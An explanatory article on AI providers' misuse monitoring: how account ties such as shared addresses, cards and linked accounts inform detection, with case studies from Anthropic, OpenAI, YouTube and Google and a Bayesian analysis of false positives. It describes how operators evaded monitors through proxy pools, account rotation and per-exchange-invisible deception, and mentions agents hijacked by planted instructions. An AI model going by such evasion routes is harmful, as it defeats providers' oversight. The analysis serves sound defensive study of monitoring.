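# Judging AI requests by the requester's connections: gains in detection and guilt by association

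## What an AI monitor can see of a requester's connections

Companies that offer AI models screen requests, largely automatically, to find the few from people who want help with fraud, hacking or weapons. The provider can examine the text of a request and its own records about the requester, including the network the account connects from, the card that pays for it, and other accounts that seem to belong to the same person. These records can expose a user whose requests look innocent one at a time. They can also lead to guilt by association, which means treating someone worse because of what connected people did, without adequate evidence that the person was involved.

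In an imaginary case, a user asks an AI model how a family of viruses suppresses the immune response of its host. The request is dual-use because the answer would help both a vaccine researcher who hopes to weaken such a virus and someone who hopes to make one more dangerous. The user has broken no rule, but their account shares a network address with one that the provider banned last month for seeking help with dangerous biology. The text of the request alone is not enough to decide whether the model should answer, and it is not obvious what the shared address adds.

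*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a closely similar real case. Someone had used one account to draft a grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The proposed work aimed to weaken the virus, and the company's classifiers did not block the application. Investigators traced the operator's logins to proxies (intermediary servers that hide where traffic comes from) that a banned "account farm" had also used. They found that the account was a relay that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had produced the application in about an hour. The shared proxies were consistent with the operator's reselling but revealed almost nothing about the scientist behind the application. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biological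 cases intended harm.

### The request, the history and the connections

An AI monitor is an automated system, often a language model, that decides whether to allow, review, restrict or ban a request, an account or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with tools). *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes monitors by what part of the record they receive, when they run, and how they score what they read. In its tests, monitors score each case from 1 to 10, and cases that reach a chosen threshold go to audit. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also stops more innocent users. Providers combine several tools. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and matching files against known material, with trained staff to assess what these systems flag.

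At a minimum, a monitor sees only a single request. That requires no file on the user and may be enough to catch plainly harmful requests, but requests about dual-use science are harder to judge. After two cases of toxin research, Anthropic concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use areas, so a classifier alone cannot both allow the benefit and prevent the harm. The company now says that safe access to such material will require "account and institutional signals".

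A monitor can also judge the account's history, because a user may spread a harmful project over many small requests. The harmful examples that Pramod and colleagues tested consist of three to thirteen steps, typically seven, none of which achieves the goal alone. *Magnet* (2026) extends the point to separate conversations, where a monitor that starts afresh each time misses capability that the user accumulates gradually. The paper recommends tracking what a user has enabled the system to produce over time. In one of Anthropic's own cases, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches. Each task was mundane, but together they served to get around European trade controls.

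*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), a study from a neighbouring field, examined 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts and found that account history alone identified automated accounts about as well as history and text combined. This is some evidence that history can provide most of the information a monitor needs, but bots are a different problem from dual-use biology, and the result may not carry over.

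New accounts have no history. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application, for example, was created shortly before it was used. But even a new account connects from an address and a device, and often has a payment card. These may be all the provider knows about it beyond the request, and they can link it to other accounts. A tie is one recorded connection between two accounts, people, organisations or agents. A relational signal is any input to a monitor that describes the requester's ties rather than their conduct.

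AI providers hold a good deal of information about users' connections. OpenAI's May 2026 *US privacy policy* covers network addresses, device identifiers, payment information, "the people with whom you interact", and phone numbers from address books that users choose to upload. OpenAI stores those phone numbers in coded form, including numbers of people who have never used its services, and keeps checking them against its accounts. It says it does this to help users find people they know. The policy also lists preventing misuse as a purpose for personal data in general.

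### Kinds of tie

Some kinds of connection reveal more than others about the requester's part in what the other account did. The table lists them from most to least revealing.

| Kind of tie | What connects the two accounts | What it would mean in the virology case |
|---|---|---|
| Same-operator link | One person or group controls both | The banned user has come back under another name |
| Coordinated action | Different people work toward a common end | Two users have divided one project between them |
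| Shared infrastructure | Both use the same address, device or payment card | Both connect through one household, laboratory, phone company or proxy |
| Membership of an organisation | Both users belong to one employer, university or group | The banned user works in another department |
| Social or commercial contact | The users know, message or pay each other | The banned user once sold the virologist a freezer |

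Investigators have to infer that accounts share an operator or are coordinated, because logs don't record either fact directly. They rely on other records, including shared infrastructure, and providers already make such inferences when they ban whole networks of accounts together. The shared address in the virology case therefore matters mainly as a clue. If it helps to establish that the banned user also runs the new account, the provider has a same-operator link. Otherwise the provider has mere association, a tie between separate people whom nobody has shown to act together.

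Even a link to one group needs careful interpretation. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small Russian freelance team that was building software for an attack-drone swarm. Eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work. If the team controlled all nine jointly, the clean record of those eight is weak evidence that they pose no risk, since the team could move the weapons work to any of them. If each freelancer had a personal account, some of the freelancers may have had no part in the weapons work.

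Shared infrastructure varies most in how many people it links. Few people use any one laptop or payment card, but many can share a network address, as Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users*, written for the network company Cloudflare. Addresses in the older internet format have run short, so many phone and broadband companies put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind a single one. The customers do not choose this or know about it. Websites that use Cloudflare limited traffic from these shared addresses three times as often as traffic from others, even though less of it looked automated (an average of 7%, against 13.1% elsewhere). Address sharing is most common in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, so a rule against suspicious addresses will harm innocent people there the most.

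Before a provider draws conclusions from a shared address, it can check what kind of address it is. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier that distinguishes, with 98% accuracy, between addresses that phone and broadband companies share among many customers, addresses of proxies and virtual private networks (VPNs), and addresses with a single subscriber. In the virology case, a single-subscriber address would suggest that the people using it belong to one household or small office, while a phone company's address would suggest that they are strangers.

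Proxies look worse because people usually choose them, but they have ordinary uses too. Cloudflare gives the example of employees who share an address through their company's VPN. Commercial proxy networks also mix different customers' requests in the same accounts. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by the Chinese company Alibaba also carried requests from two other firms, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Some people don't know that their requests go through such accounts. Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, forwarded its customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model. A monitor that assumes each account is one person would misjudge all of these people.

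A requester's organisation can help a monitor decide what to investigate, but it doesn't establish misuse. In another of Anthropic's cases, a classifier had blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The company investigated further partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. But when it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

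Social and commercial contacts are even weaker evidence. A phone number in someone's address book may belong to a sister or to a plumber who came once, and the number's owner had no say in whether it was uploaded.

Users can resemble each other without having any tie. Two strangers may both write in Portuguese, ask about poxviruses and work at night. Resemblance can be evidence of a tie when it is specific enough, for instance if both accounts upload the same unpublished draft. Resemblance and ties are easy to confuse because connected people tend to resemble each other, a tendency called homophily. Virologists mostly work with other virologists, so a virologist's contacts will ask about viruses far more often than the average user does. A cluster of connected accounts with similar questions may be a conspiracy, but any university department would show the same pattern.

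### What a provider can do about a suspicious account

The possible responses run roughly from mild to severe:

1. Closer review. A more capable model or a member of staff looks at the account in context. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, describe this division of labour on large platforms, where small, fast models handle the volume and language models take the doubtful cases or summarise evidence for human reviewers. The user may never notice, but somebody may read private conversations.
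2. Identity check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks individuals for a physical government document and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations also for a legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* mentions similar requests and allows no exceptions. A check of this kind can establish who the virologist is, though not what the answer is for.
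3. Restricted features. The user keeps the account but loses the riskiest capabilities or has to qualify for them. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would open advanced cybersecurity work in its Astra model to a group of testers first.
4. Refusal. The model declines to answer.
5. Ban. OpenAI may also ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Users can appeal.
6. Report to the authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A successful appeal can restore an account, but the provider cannot call back a police inquiry.

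The order is not strict. One refused answer may harm a researcher less than going months without a needed feature. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists legal requirements, the severity of the violation and past or repeat violations among the factors that decide its response. These all concern the law or the user's own conduct, so a ban based on a connection needs some other justification.

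### How often a flag is wrong

The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad. If 10 of 100,000 accounts that ask about virology belong to people with harmful aims, the base rate is 0.01%. A false positive is an innocent case that the monitor flags, such as a vaccine researcher flagged because a stranger uses the same phone company. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad. If the monitor flags 1,000 of those 100,000 accounts and 8 of the flagged accounts belong to people with harmful aims, its precision is 0.8%.

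A monitor that does well in tests may still have poor precision in use. In Pramod and colleagues' main set of multi-step attacks, about half the conversations (582 of 1,165) are harmful. They point out that misuse is rare in reality, so they measure how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of innocent conversations. Applied to the 100,000 virology accounts, that limit would still allow nearly 10,000 false positives. A relational signal may improve precision, and the size of the gain depends on how much more often the signal appears among bad accounts than among innocent ones.

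How much precision a provider needs depends on what it does with the flagged accounts. If a reviewer checks all 1,000, 992 innocent people lose some privacy. If the provider bans them all, those 992 people lose a tool they may need for their work, and reporting them to the police would be worse. Whether a monitor should use connections therefore depends on the tie, the evidence for it and the response it would trigger. In the virology case, the shared address might justify reviewing the account's history but fall far short of justifying a ban. Solid proof that the banned user controls the new account could justify a ban even if the question about viruses were innocent.

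## Recognising several accounts as one operator

When a provider correctly links two accounts to the same operator, it judges that person only by their own conduct. If the banned user in the virology case opened the new account, the same person asked for dangerous biology last month and is asking about immune suppression now. A provider that considers the two requests together is reading one person's history. Guilt by association becomes a danger when the link is false. The provider then punishes a stranger while believing it has caught the culprit, so it has less reason to hesitate than it would with someone who merely knows the culprit.

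When the operator is a group, a correct link between accounts means that they serve the same project, but some of the people using them may not know what that project is.

### A task spread over many accounts

A monitor that reads each account's history separately can miss a project that runs across several accounts. If someone split a seven-step project, like those in Pramod and colleagues' tests, among seven accounts, each history would hold a single step, and the monitor would have no more information than if it saw only one request at a time. Tracking what a user has accumulated over time, as *Magnet* recommends, also requires knowing which accounts belong to that user.

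In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to run the characters on more than 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. Anthropic reports that the deception was not visible inside any exchange, although Claude's reasoning picked up on the harm in a few sampled cases. A customer who wants a companion character is not suspicious, but a studio that runs thousands of them and passes them off as real people is committing fraud. Anthropic banned the studio's throwaway organisational accounts and its employees' accounts.

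OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam aimed at young men in Indonesia and very likely run from Cambodia. The scam involved a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one customer of OpenAI's API. The scammers wrote advertisements for a fake dating agency, and an automated chatbot played its flirtatious receptionist. Human "mentors" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the victims to pay for increasingly expensive tasks.

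The scammers also asked for help with their website, their accounts, and translation between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. An account used only for these tasks would have looked like it belonged to an ordinary small office. Other requests were plainly for fraud, such as those for daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount to aim for in the final extraction. A few users who wanted tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". If the accounts belonged together, the openly fraudulent requests showed what the ordinary ones were for. OpenAI banned the whole cluster. The case study describes the scheme in detail but does not identify the records that linked the accounts, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the links were.

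### The distillation networks

The largest networks in Anthropic's report were used for distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. Distillation is a standard technique, but Anthropic calls it illicit when someone does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without authorisation. The company does not offer Claude in China, and it says Chinese AI companies reached the model through proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards.

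A request to fix a piece of software looks the same whether the answer goes to a programmer or into a training set. Scale sets a campaign to collect training data apart, but the operator can hide it by using many accounts. The table gives Anthropic's counts for three companies. The daily averages are simple divisions that assume each company used its accounts evenly.

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Traffic in the period measured | Average per account per day | Total attributed to the company |
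|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak | About 860 | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | Fewer than 6 | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 exchanges in ten days | About 280 | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 |

Moonshot's accounts averaged as many requests as one might expect from a person who uses a chatbot a few times a day, so no sensible limit on requests per account would have caught them. Alibaba's average was much higher, but a legitimate business that builds Claude into its software could easily match it.

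Each of Alibaba's requests also contained the same fixed prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. Identical wording from thousands of supposedly separate customers is good evidence of common control if the wording is unusual. Popular programming tools also insert identical instructions into every user's requests, so a provider has to rule out a shared tool first.

### Acting against the operator

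Banning accounts achieves little if the operator can easily replace them. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious activity to a specific organisation instead of banning proxy accounts one by one. It says this allows more comprehensive enforcement. Once investigators know an organisation's habits, they can use them to look for its other accounts, including new ones that have done nothing else to attract attention.

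The drawback is that one wrong attribution can lead to every customer in the cluster losing their account, whereas a wrong decision about a single account affects only one customer. It also distorts later investigations that treat the cluster as known bad. Anthropic says it attributed the distillation campaigns with high confidence, but it made those attributions itself, and they concern companies that compete with it.

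Anthropic also uses identity checks when it suspects an account but lacks enough evidence to ban it. Signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, can lead its systems to demand verification, and it bans accounts that fail.

An identity check suits a doubtful link well because it tests whether the same person runs both accounts. If the virologist proves to be a different person from the banned user, the case for a shared operator is much weaker. But the proxy services already use false identities, so passing the check is not conclusive. Failing it is even harder to interpret, because the user may be a reseller or an honest person who has no suitable document or does not want to send one to an AI company. A provider that bans everyone who fails is in effect treating an unproven link as sufficient grounds for a ban unless the user can disprove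 it.

### Shared records without a shared operator

Providers usually infer that several accounts have one operator from shared IP addresses, devices and payment methods, but innocent people share all of these too. Phone companies put strangers behind one IP address. A library computer has many users in a week, and a second-hand laptop may carry a device identifier that a provider associates with the previous owner. An employer may pay for twenty accounts with one card.

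Several matches between accounts are better evidence than one, but they are not always independent. A married couple may share a home connection, a tablet and a credit card. A monitor that treats these matches as independent will rate it as nearly certain that the couple are one person, although all three matches result from their living together. A better test is whether the accounts match in ways that a shared household or workplace would not explain, such as taking up the same unfinished task.

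The content of requests can also help link accounts, with similar limits. In another of OpenAI's cases, a small set of accounts drafted emails in the name of employees of one Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote in Chinese and were mostly active during mainland business hours. The consultancy's name is stronger evidence of a link because it fits very few people, whereas the language and hours fit an enormous number. But colleagues at a genuine consultancy would also write for the same firm, so even this match needs some evidence about what the firm does.

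Fraud also creates misleading links. Some of Alibaba's accounts used residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home internet connections. A Claude user in one of those homes could unknowingly share an IP address with a fraudulent account. Stolen payment cards are a worse problem. If a thief uses one to pay for fifty accounts and the card's owner also has an account, the payment records link the owner to all fifty.

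Thieves can also take over a legitimate customer's access. Anthropic describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, who stole keys to AI services from a target's software suppliers. (A key is a code that lets a program use a model at the customer's expense.) The criminals used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, so the attacks came through the access of a customer who was also a victim. Before a provider extends a ban from such an account to the owner's other accounts, it needs to know who was using the account at the time.

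### One account with many people behind it

Resale causes the opposite problem by making many users look like one. The relay behind the orthopoxvirus application exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days for its various customers. A monitor that treated the relay as a single user might have combined harmless questions from different customers into a plan that none of them had.

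The Moonshot network, with its unwitting customers, had this problem on a much larger scale. One customer, whom Anthropic judges likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance camera records of a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Another, an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company, exposed live passwords in the process. Both would appear in Anthropic's records as traffic from accounts Moonshot controlled.

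A link among those accounts therefore shows who ran them, but not who wrote any given request. That is enough to justify closing the accounts, since Moonshot had no right to them, but not to justify treating the engineer as part of a distillation campaign or the surveillance request as evidence of Moonshot's own intentions. Customers cannot always protect themselves by choosing a reputable supplier. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, ran a proxy service through a shell company that did not disclose the connection.

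### YouTube's false links in 2025

AI companies have published little about cases where they wrongly linked accounts to one another. The best-documented mistakes involve YouTube and Google accounts, where the people affected could complain to a large audience.

In November 2025 YouTube terminated a secondary channel of Enderman, a YouTuber with more than 350,000 subscribers who makes videos about Windows. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that YouTube told him by email that the channel was linked to another it had terminated for three or more copyright strikes. Enderman said he had no connection with that channel, which had a Japanese name. YouTube also warned that it would terminate his main channel unless it reinstated the linked one, and the main channel disappeared soon afterwards. Other creators reported the same false link. Sportskeeda's *Why was Enderman’s YouTube channel removed?* quotes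 an appeal for help from one of them, Scrachit Gaming, which had 402,000 subscribers. YouTube restored the channels within about a day.

YouTube removed Enderman's main channel because it had wrongly linked the Japanese channel to Enderman's secondary channel, and then correctly linked the secondary channel to the main one. An error in one link carries through any correct links that follow, so long chains are especially risky. If a provider is 95% sure of each of three links, and the errors are independent, it should be only about 86% sure that the first and last accounts have the same operator.

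Enderman blamed AI. In a video quoted in SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned*, he expressed surprise that YouTube would let AI alone terminate a channel. SlashGear points out that it is unclear from either the video or the appeal he filmed whether a person had looked at the channel, and that nobody outside YouTube knows exactly how it decides that channels are connected.

YouTube has denied that automation was the cause, according to It's FOSS's opinion column *YouTube’s AI is Breaking the Creator Ecosystem*. PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* summarises a longer statement about terminations in general, which the company issued on 13 November. YouTube said its staff had reviewed hundreds of social media posts and the channels they concerned, and had found no bugs or known issues. They upheld the vast majority of terminations and overturned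 a handful. YouTube also said it uses both automation and people to find channels related to a terminated one.

None of this explains why several tech channels appeared to belong to a stranger in Japan. The evidence accepted as proof of a link matters more here than whether a machine or a person made the final decision. A system can work as intended and still link strangers if its designers let it accept weak evidence, and a human reviewer who saw only the same misleading records would not have prevented the mistake.

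YouTube's rule on related channels also goes beyond shared control. The owner of a terminated channel may not use, possess or create any other, and PPC Land reports that the rule extends to channels that repeatedly or prominently feature the owner. That may stop a banned creator from returning on a channel in a friend's name. But it could also affect a channel that somebody else owns and runs if the banned creator is a regular guest. YouTube would then be acting on an association between two people.

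Even a true link can lead to an unreasonable penalty. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* mentions a creator who lost a channel with more than 100,000 subscribers over a comment they had written from a different account at the age of 13. YouTube apologised and called the ban a mistake. Even when a provider correctly links accounts to one operator, the operator's conduct still has to be serious enough to justify the response.

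### Google's suspension in 2026

On 28 November 2026 Noah Dunnagan, a programmer, announced that Google had disabled his secondary account. TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reports that he had created the account a few years earlier. Google claimed in its notice that a bot had created the account or used it alongside multiple other accounts.

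Dunnagan at first suspected Antigravity, Google's AI programming tool. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he said the tool had demanded an identity check before he could use its models, and that Google banned the account while he was trying to complete it. Google restored the account within a day. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he then thought a long period of inactivity followed by the start of a trial had set off the company's fraud detection.

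Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said it had nothing to do with AI usage. It blamed automated systems that look for signs of account hijacking or abuse, and compared them to a bank's checks for fraudulent access. This fits poorly with the original notice, which concerned someone running a batch of accounts with a bot, not the victim of a hijacking. In its public explanation, as the press reported it, Google did not identify the other accounts or say what had connected them to Dunnagan's.

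The company promised to let more users resolve such suspensions themselves with a code sent by text message. That should help people who have lost control of an account, and it may deter cheap bots. A phone number is weaker evidence of whether several accounts share an operator, because one person can have several numbers and a family can share one.

Google also says that people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity normally get a warning and then lose only that service, not their email and photographs. This limit does not cover mistakes by the systems that protect the whole account. Sharma also describes a developer, Ed Andersen, who said that an attempt to buy fried chicken with his phone froze his Google payments account. The freeze stopped his advertising income, which suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. The problem spread because Google had no doubt that all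 three belonged to Andersen.

### What providers publish about errors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish many counts of the accounts they remove, but none of them appears to publish how often it links accounts by mistake. Google's *Influence operations bulletin Q2 2026* (2026), for example, lists 34, 108 and 49 YouTube channels that the company terminated in three operations linked to India. These numbers give the size of each supposed network but not how many channels were included by mistake. The accuracy figure for Cloudflare's address classifier does not provide this error rate either, because it does not cover who controls the accounts behind an address.

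YouTube comes closest, but the appeals data in Google's *Transparency Report* cover videos removed for breaking YouTube's rules, not the termination of linked channels. Search Engine Journal reports that YouTube has told creators it reverses only "a small percentage" of enforcement actions. That figure covers every kind of violation and includes only the errors that creators managed to get reversed. Several creators got their channels back only after their complaints had spread on social media, and the figure omits errors affecting owners of small channels who gave up.

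An error rate for account linking would also need to count people as well as accounts, because one person can own many accounts. Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers’ livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted* reports that YouTube's support team said in December 2025 that the company had terminated over 12 million channels that year, but that a single "scammy account" can have hundreds of them. Suppose that a platform terminates a million channels, of which 990,000 belong to scammers with about 200 each and 10,000 belong to 10,000 innocent people. Only 1% of the terminations are wrong, but there are only about 5,000 scammers, so about two thirds of the people who lost a channel are innocent.

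Providers that use identity checks already have some of the data needed to estimate roughly how often they link accounts wrongly. If a provider asks the holders of 1,000 linked accounts to verify themselves, and 100 prove to be separate people with no common operator, at least a tenth of the accounts were wrongly linked, unless some of those people forged their documents. The true share could be much higher, because some of the other 900 may be honest users who left instead of verifying.

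## How much a connection can prove

Suppose an identity check convinces the provider that the virologist and the banned user are different people. Their accounts still share a network address. If people who misuse AI models share addresses with banned accounts more often than other users do, the shared address is some evidence that the virologist is a misuser. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often misusers have such ties, and what the provider should conclude also depends on how rare misusers are.

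### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines these two quantities. Let M stand for an account that belongs to a misuser, I for an innocent account, and T for a tie to a banned account. P(M | T) is the probability that an account belongs to a misuser, given that it has the tie. According to the rule,

P(M | T) = P(T | M) × P(M) / P(T)

The same equation holds for innocent accounts, with I in place of M. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(T) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

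P(M | T) / P(I | T) = [P(T | M) / P(T | I)] × [P(M) / P(I)]

The left-hand side is the odds of misuse once the provider knows about the tie, and P(M) / P(I) is the odds beforehand. The remaining fraction, P(T | M) / P(T | I), is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the tie is among misusers than among innocent users. The provider multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio to get the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the tie doesn't change the odds.

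The ratio depends on the kind of tie. It is close to 1 for an IP address that a phone company assigns to many customers. It should be much higher for a shared payment card, although stolen cards reduce it.

### An invented example

If a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 1,000 of them belong to misusers, the odds that a random account belongs to a misuser are 1 to 999. If 20% of misusers and 0.5% of other users have a tie to a banned account, such a tie has a likelihood ratio of 40.

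The tie is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it picks out 200 misusers and 4,995 innocent users, so just under 4% of the users it picks out are misusers. It also misses the other 800 misusers. Not having a tie is little reassurance, since it lowers the probability of misuse only from 0.1% to 0.08%.

The provider also has a content flag, which fires for 60% of misusers and 1% of other users. Its likelihood ratio is 60, but alone it is not much more precise than the tie. The table shows the results of combining the flag and the tie.

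| Accounts selected | Misusers | Innocent users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to a banned account | 200 | 4,995 | 3.85% |
| Content flag | 600 | 9,990 | 5.7% |
| Both, if the signals are independent | 120 | About 50 | 71% |
| Both, if the flag fires for 10% of innocent linked users | 120 | About 500 | 19% |

If the signals are independent, the provider can multiply their ratios. The odds become 40 × 60 / 999, or about 2.4 to 1, which raises the probability from under 10% with either signal alone to about 71% with both.

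All these results depend on the base rate. If 0.01% of accounts belonged to misusers, as in the earlier virology example, only 0.4% of accounts with the tie would belong to misusers. Even at a base rate of 0.1%, a single signal would need a likelihood ratio of about 19,000 to make the provider 95% sure that an account belonged to a misuser.

Test data in which misuse is common, like those of Pramod and colleagues, can hide this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that behave abnormally, for instance because an attacker has planted instructions in what they read. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained ranked a random attack above a random innocent session about 88% of the time, but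 at an attack rate of 2% it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 4, so at a base rate of 0.1% only 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

The detector's precision at the 2% rate also varied from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many innocent sessions resembled attacks. A likelihood ratio therefore depends on the innocent users as well as the detector. A biology flag that works well for a provider whose customers are mostly programmers may work badly for one that serves many virologists.

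The figures for the invented content flag may be optimistic too. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a monitor that reads a model's internal activity while the model works. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks of agent activity when they set it to flag at most 5% of benign records. The ratio of these figures is about 19, which is only a rough guide because a record can contain many chunks.

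### Counting one fact twice

In practice, a tie and a content flag are often not independent. Many innocent linked users may work at the same institutes as banned users and ask about the same viruses. Suppose the content flag fires for 10% of innocent linked users instead of 1%. The flag's likelihood ratio among linked accounts is then 60% / 10% = 6. The odds of misuse are 40 × 6 / 999, which is a probability of about 19%.

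The monitor in this case counts one fact twice, because working in virology gives a person both contacts who ask about viruses and reasons to ask about them. Once the provider knows about the tie, a question about viruses is weaker evidence of misuse, since innocent users with that tie are more likely to ask one. Precision is very sensitive to this. If the flag fires for more than 2.4% of innocent linked users, most people with both signals are innocent.

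Dependence can also make a combination stronger. If misusers with ties work together and ask especially blatant questions, the flag might fire for 90% of them instead of 60%. The probability would then be about 26%. Either way, the provider needs to know how often the flag fires among accounts that have the tie, which it can estimate by having staff examine a random sample of them.

Simple statistical monitors often skip this step. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, multiplies likelihood ratios as if all signals were independent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) notes that its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, but it tends to rank cases in the right order. The invented example fits this description. Accounts with both signals are still the most suspicious even when the signals are dependent, so the provider can sensibly review them first, but it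 would be a mistake to treat the 71% as a real probability and ban people on that basis.

In the simplest kind of dependence, k equally accurate estimates whose normally distributed errors have a correlation of ρ are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones, a result cited in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026). Three estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth only about 1.15 independent ones. The formula does not apply exactly to yes-or-no signals, but it gives an idea of how little a monitor may gain from the married couple's shared address, tablet and credit card.

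Shao and colleagues also tested whether language models account for dependence between reports. They asked models to estimate the probability of a hidden fact using six reports from two sources, with each report 65% reliable. When the prompt gave the exact degree of dependence, the estimates from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source at every level of dependence. When three reports were certain to agree because they repeated the same source, it counted them as nearly three independent reports instead of one.

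A monitor rarely knows exactly how its signals depend on each other. When the researchers replaced the main figures with a verbal description, Opus matched the exact answer in only 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. The models no longer had the information needed to calculate that answer, so the results don't show that they reasoned badly. The results suggest that a provider cannot leave the problem to a capable model without giving it measurements.

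Telling the model to count each source only once can also cause errors. When the reports were independent, this instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate because they discarded good evidence. A monitor with a similar rule might ignore a suspicious request just because the account that sent it was already in a suspicious cluster.

The layout of a case file can also cause double counting. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) found that splitting the same content into separate records shifted models' judgements by about 10 to 33 percentage points, while wrongly merging separate evidence shifted them by about 9 to 32 points the other way. If a file lists "shares an address with a banned account" and "belongs to a high-risk cluster" on separate lines, a language model may treat them as two reasons for suspicion, even if the shared address is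 the only reason the account is in the cluster.

### Why connected people resemble each other

Misusers are often connected to other misusers, just as fraudulent insurance claims are often connected to each other. Such patterns have three common explanations. People choose company similar to themselves (selection), they affect each other's behaviour (influence), or the same outside events affect them all (shared circumstances).

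*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the difference with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. They may have become friends because they both enjoy taking risks. Or they may both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying.

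In the virology case, two users who ask how to make a virus more dangerous may have met because they shared that interest, or one may have recruited the other. An outbreak near their laboratory may also have given both an innocent reason to ask. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this last problem environmental confounding, and notes that measuring all the traits that bring people together would require extremely rich data.

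If users tend to start asking dangerous questions soon after their contacts do, that does not prove that the contacts influenced them. Shalizi and Thomas show why, using two friends, Ian and Joey. Joey's past behaviour is evidence about Joey's character and, because friends tend to be similar, about Ian's character too. Ian's character affects what Ian does next, so Joey's behaviour can predict Ian's later behaviour even if neither influences the other. Statistical controls solve this only if the researcher has measured the traits that affect both friendship and behaviour.

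Other researchers had suggested using one-sided friendships to distinguish influence from similarity of character. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas similarity should work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested this idea by simulating 5,000 networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. In about 77% of them, the estimated effect was still larger in the direction that would suggest influence. This happened because people tended to name friends with particular traits, and those traits also affected how behaviour changed over time.

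In another simulation, people began with random choices and then copied their neighbours, who were mostly of the same social type. After a while, one type seemed to prefer a particular choice, although type had no effect on anyone's preferences. The association reversed during a single run. Similarly, if a trick for evading safeguards happened to spread among chemists, a monitor might start to treat chemists as dangerous, even though the trick could just as easily have spread among physicists.

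Data on groups have a related limitation, which *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) calls the reflection problem. In the simplest version of Manski's model, a person's behaviour depends on their own tendency, a, and on the group's average behaviour, m, multiplied by the strength of influence, β. If everyone in the group has the same tendency, then m = a + βm, so m = a / (1 − β). If 2% of the requests from a university department are suspicious, the members might have a tendency of 2% and no influence on each other, or a tendency of 1% that influence doubles (β = 0.5). Because both produce the same 2%, collecting more requests from the department would not reveal which is true.

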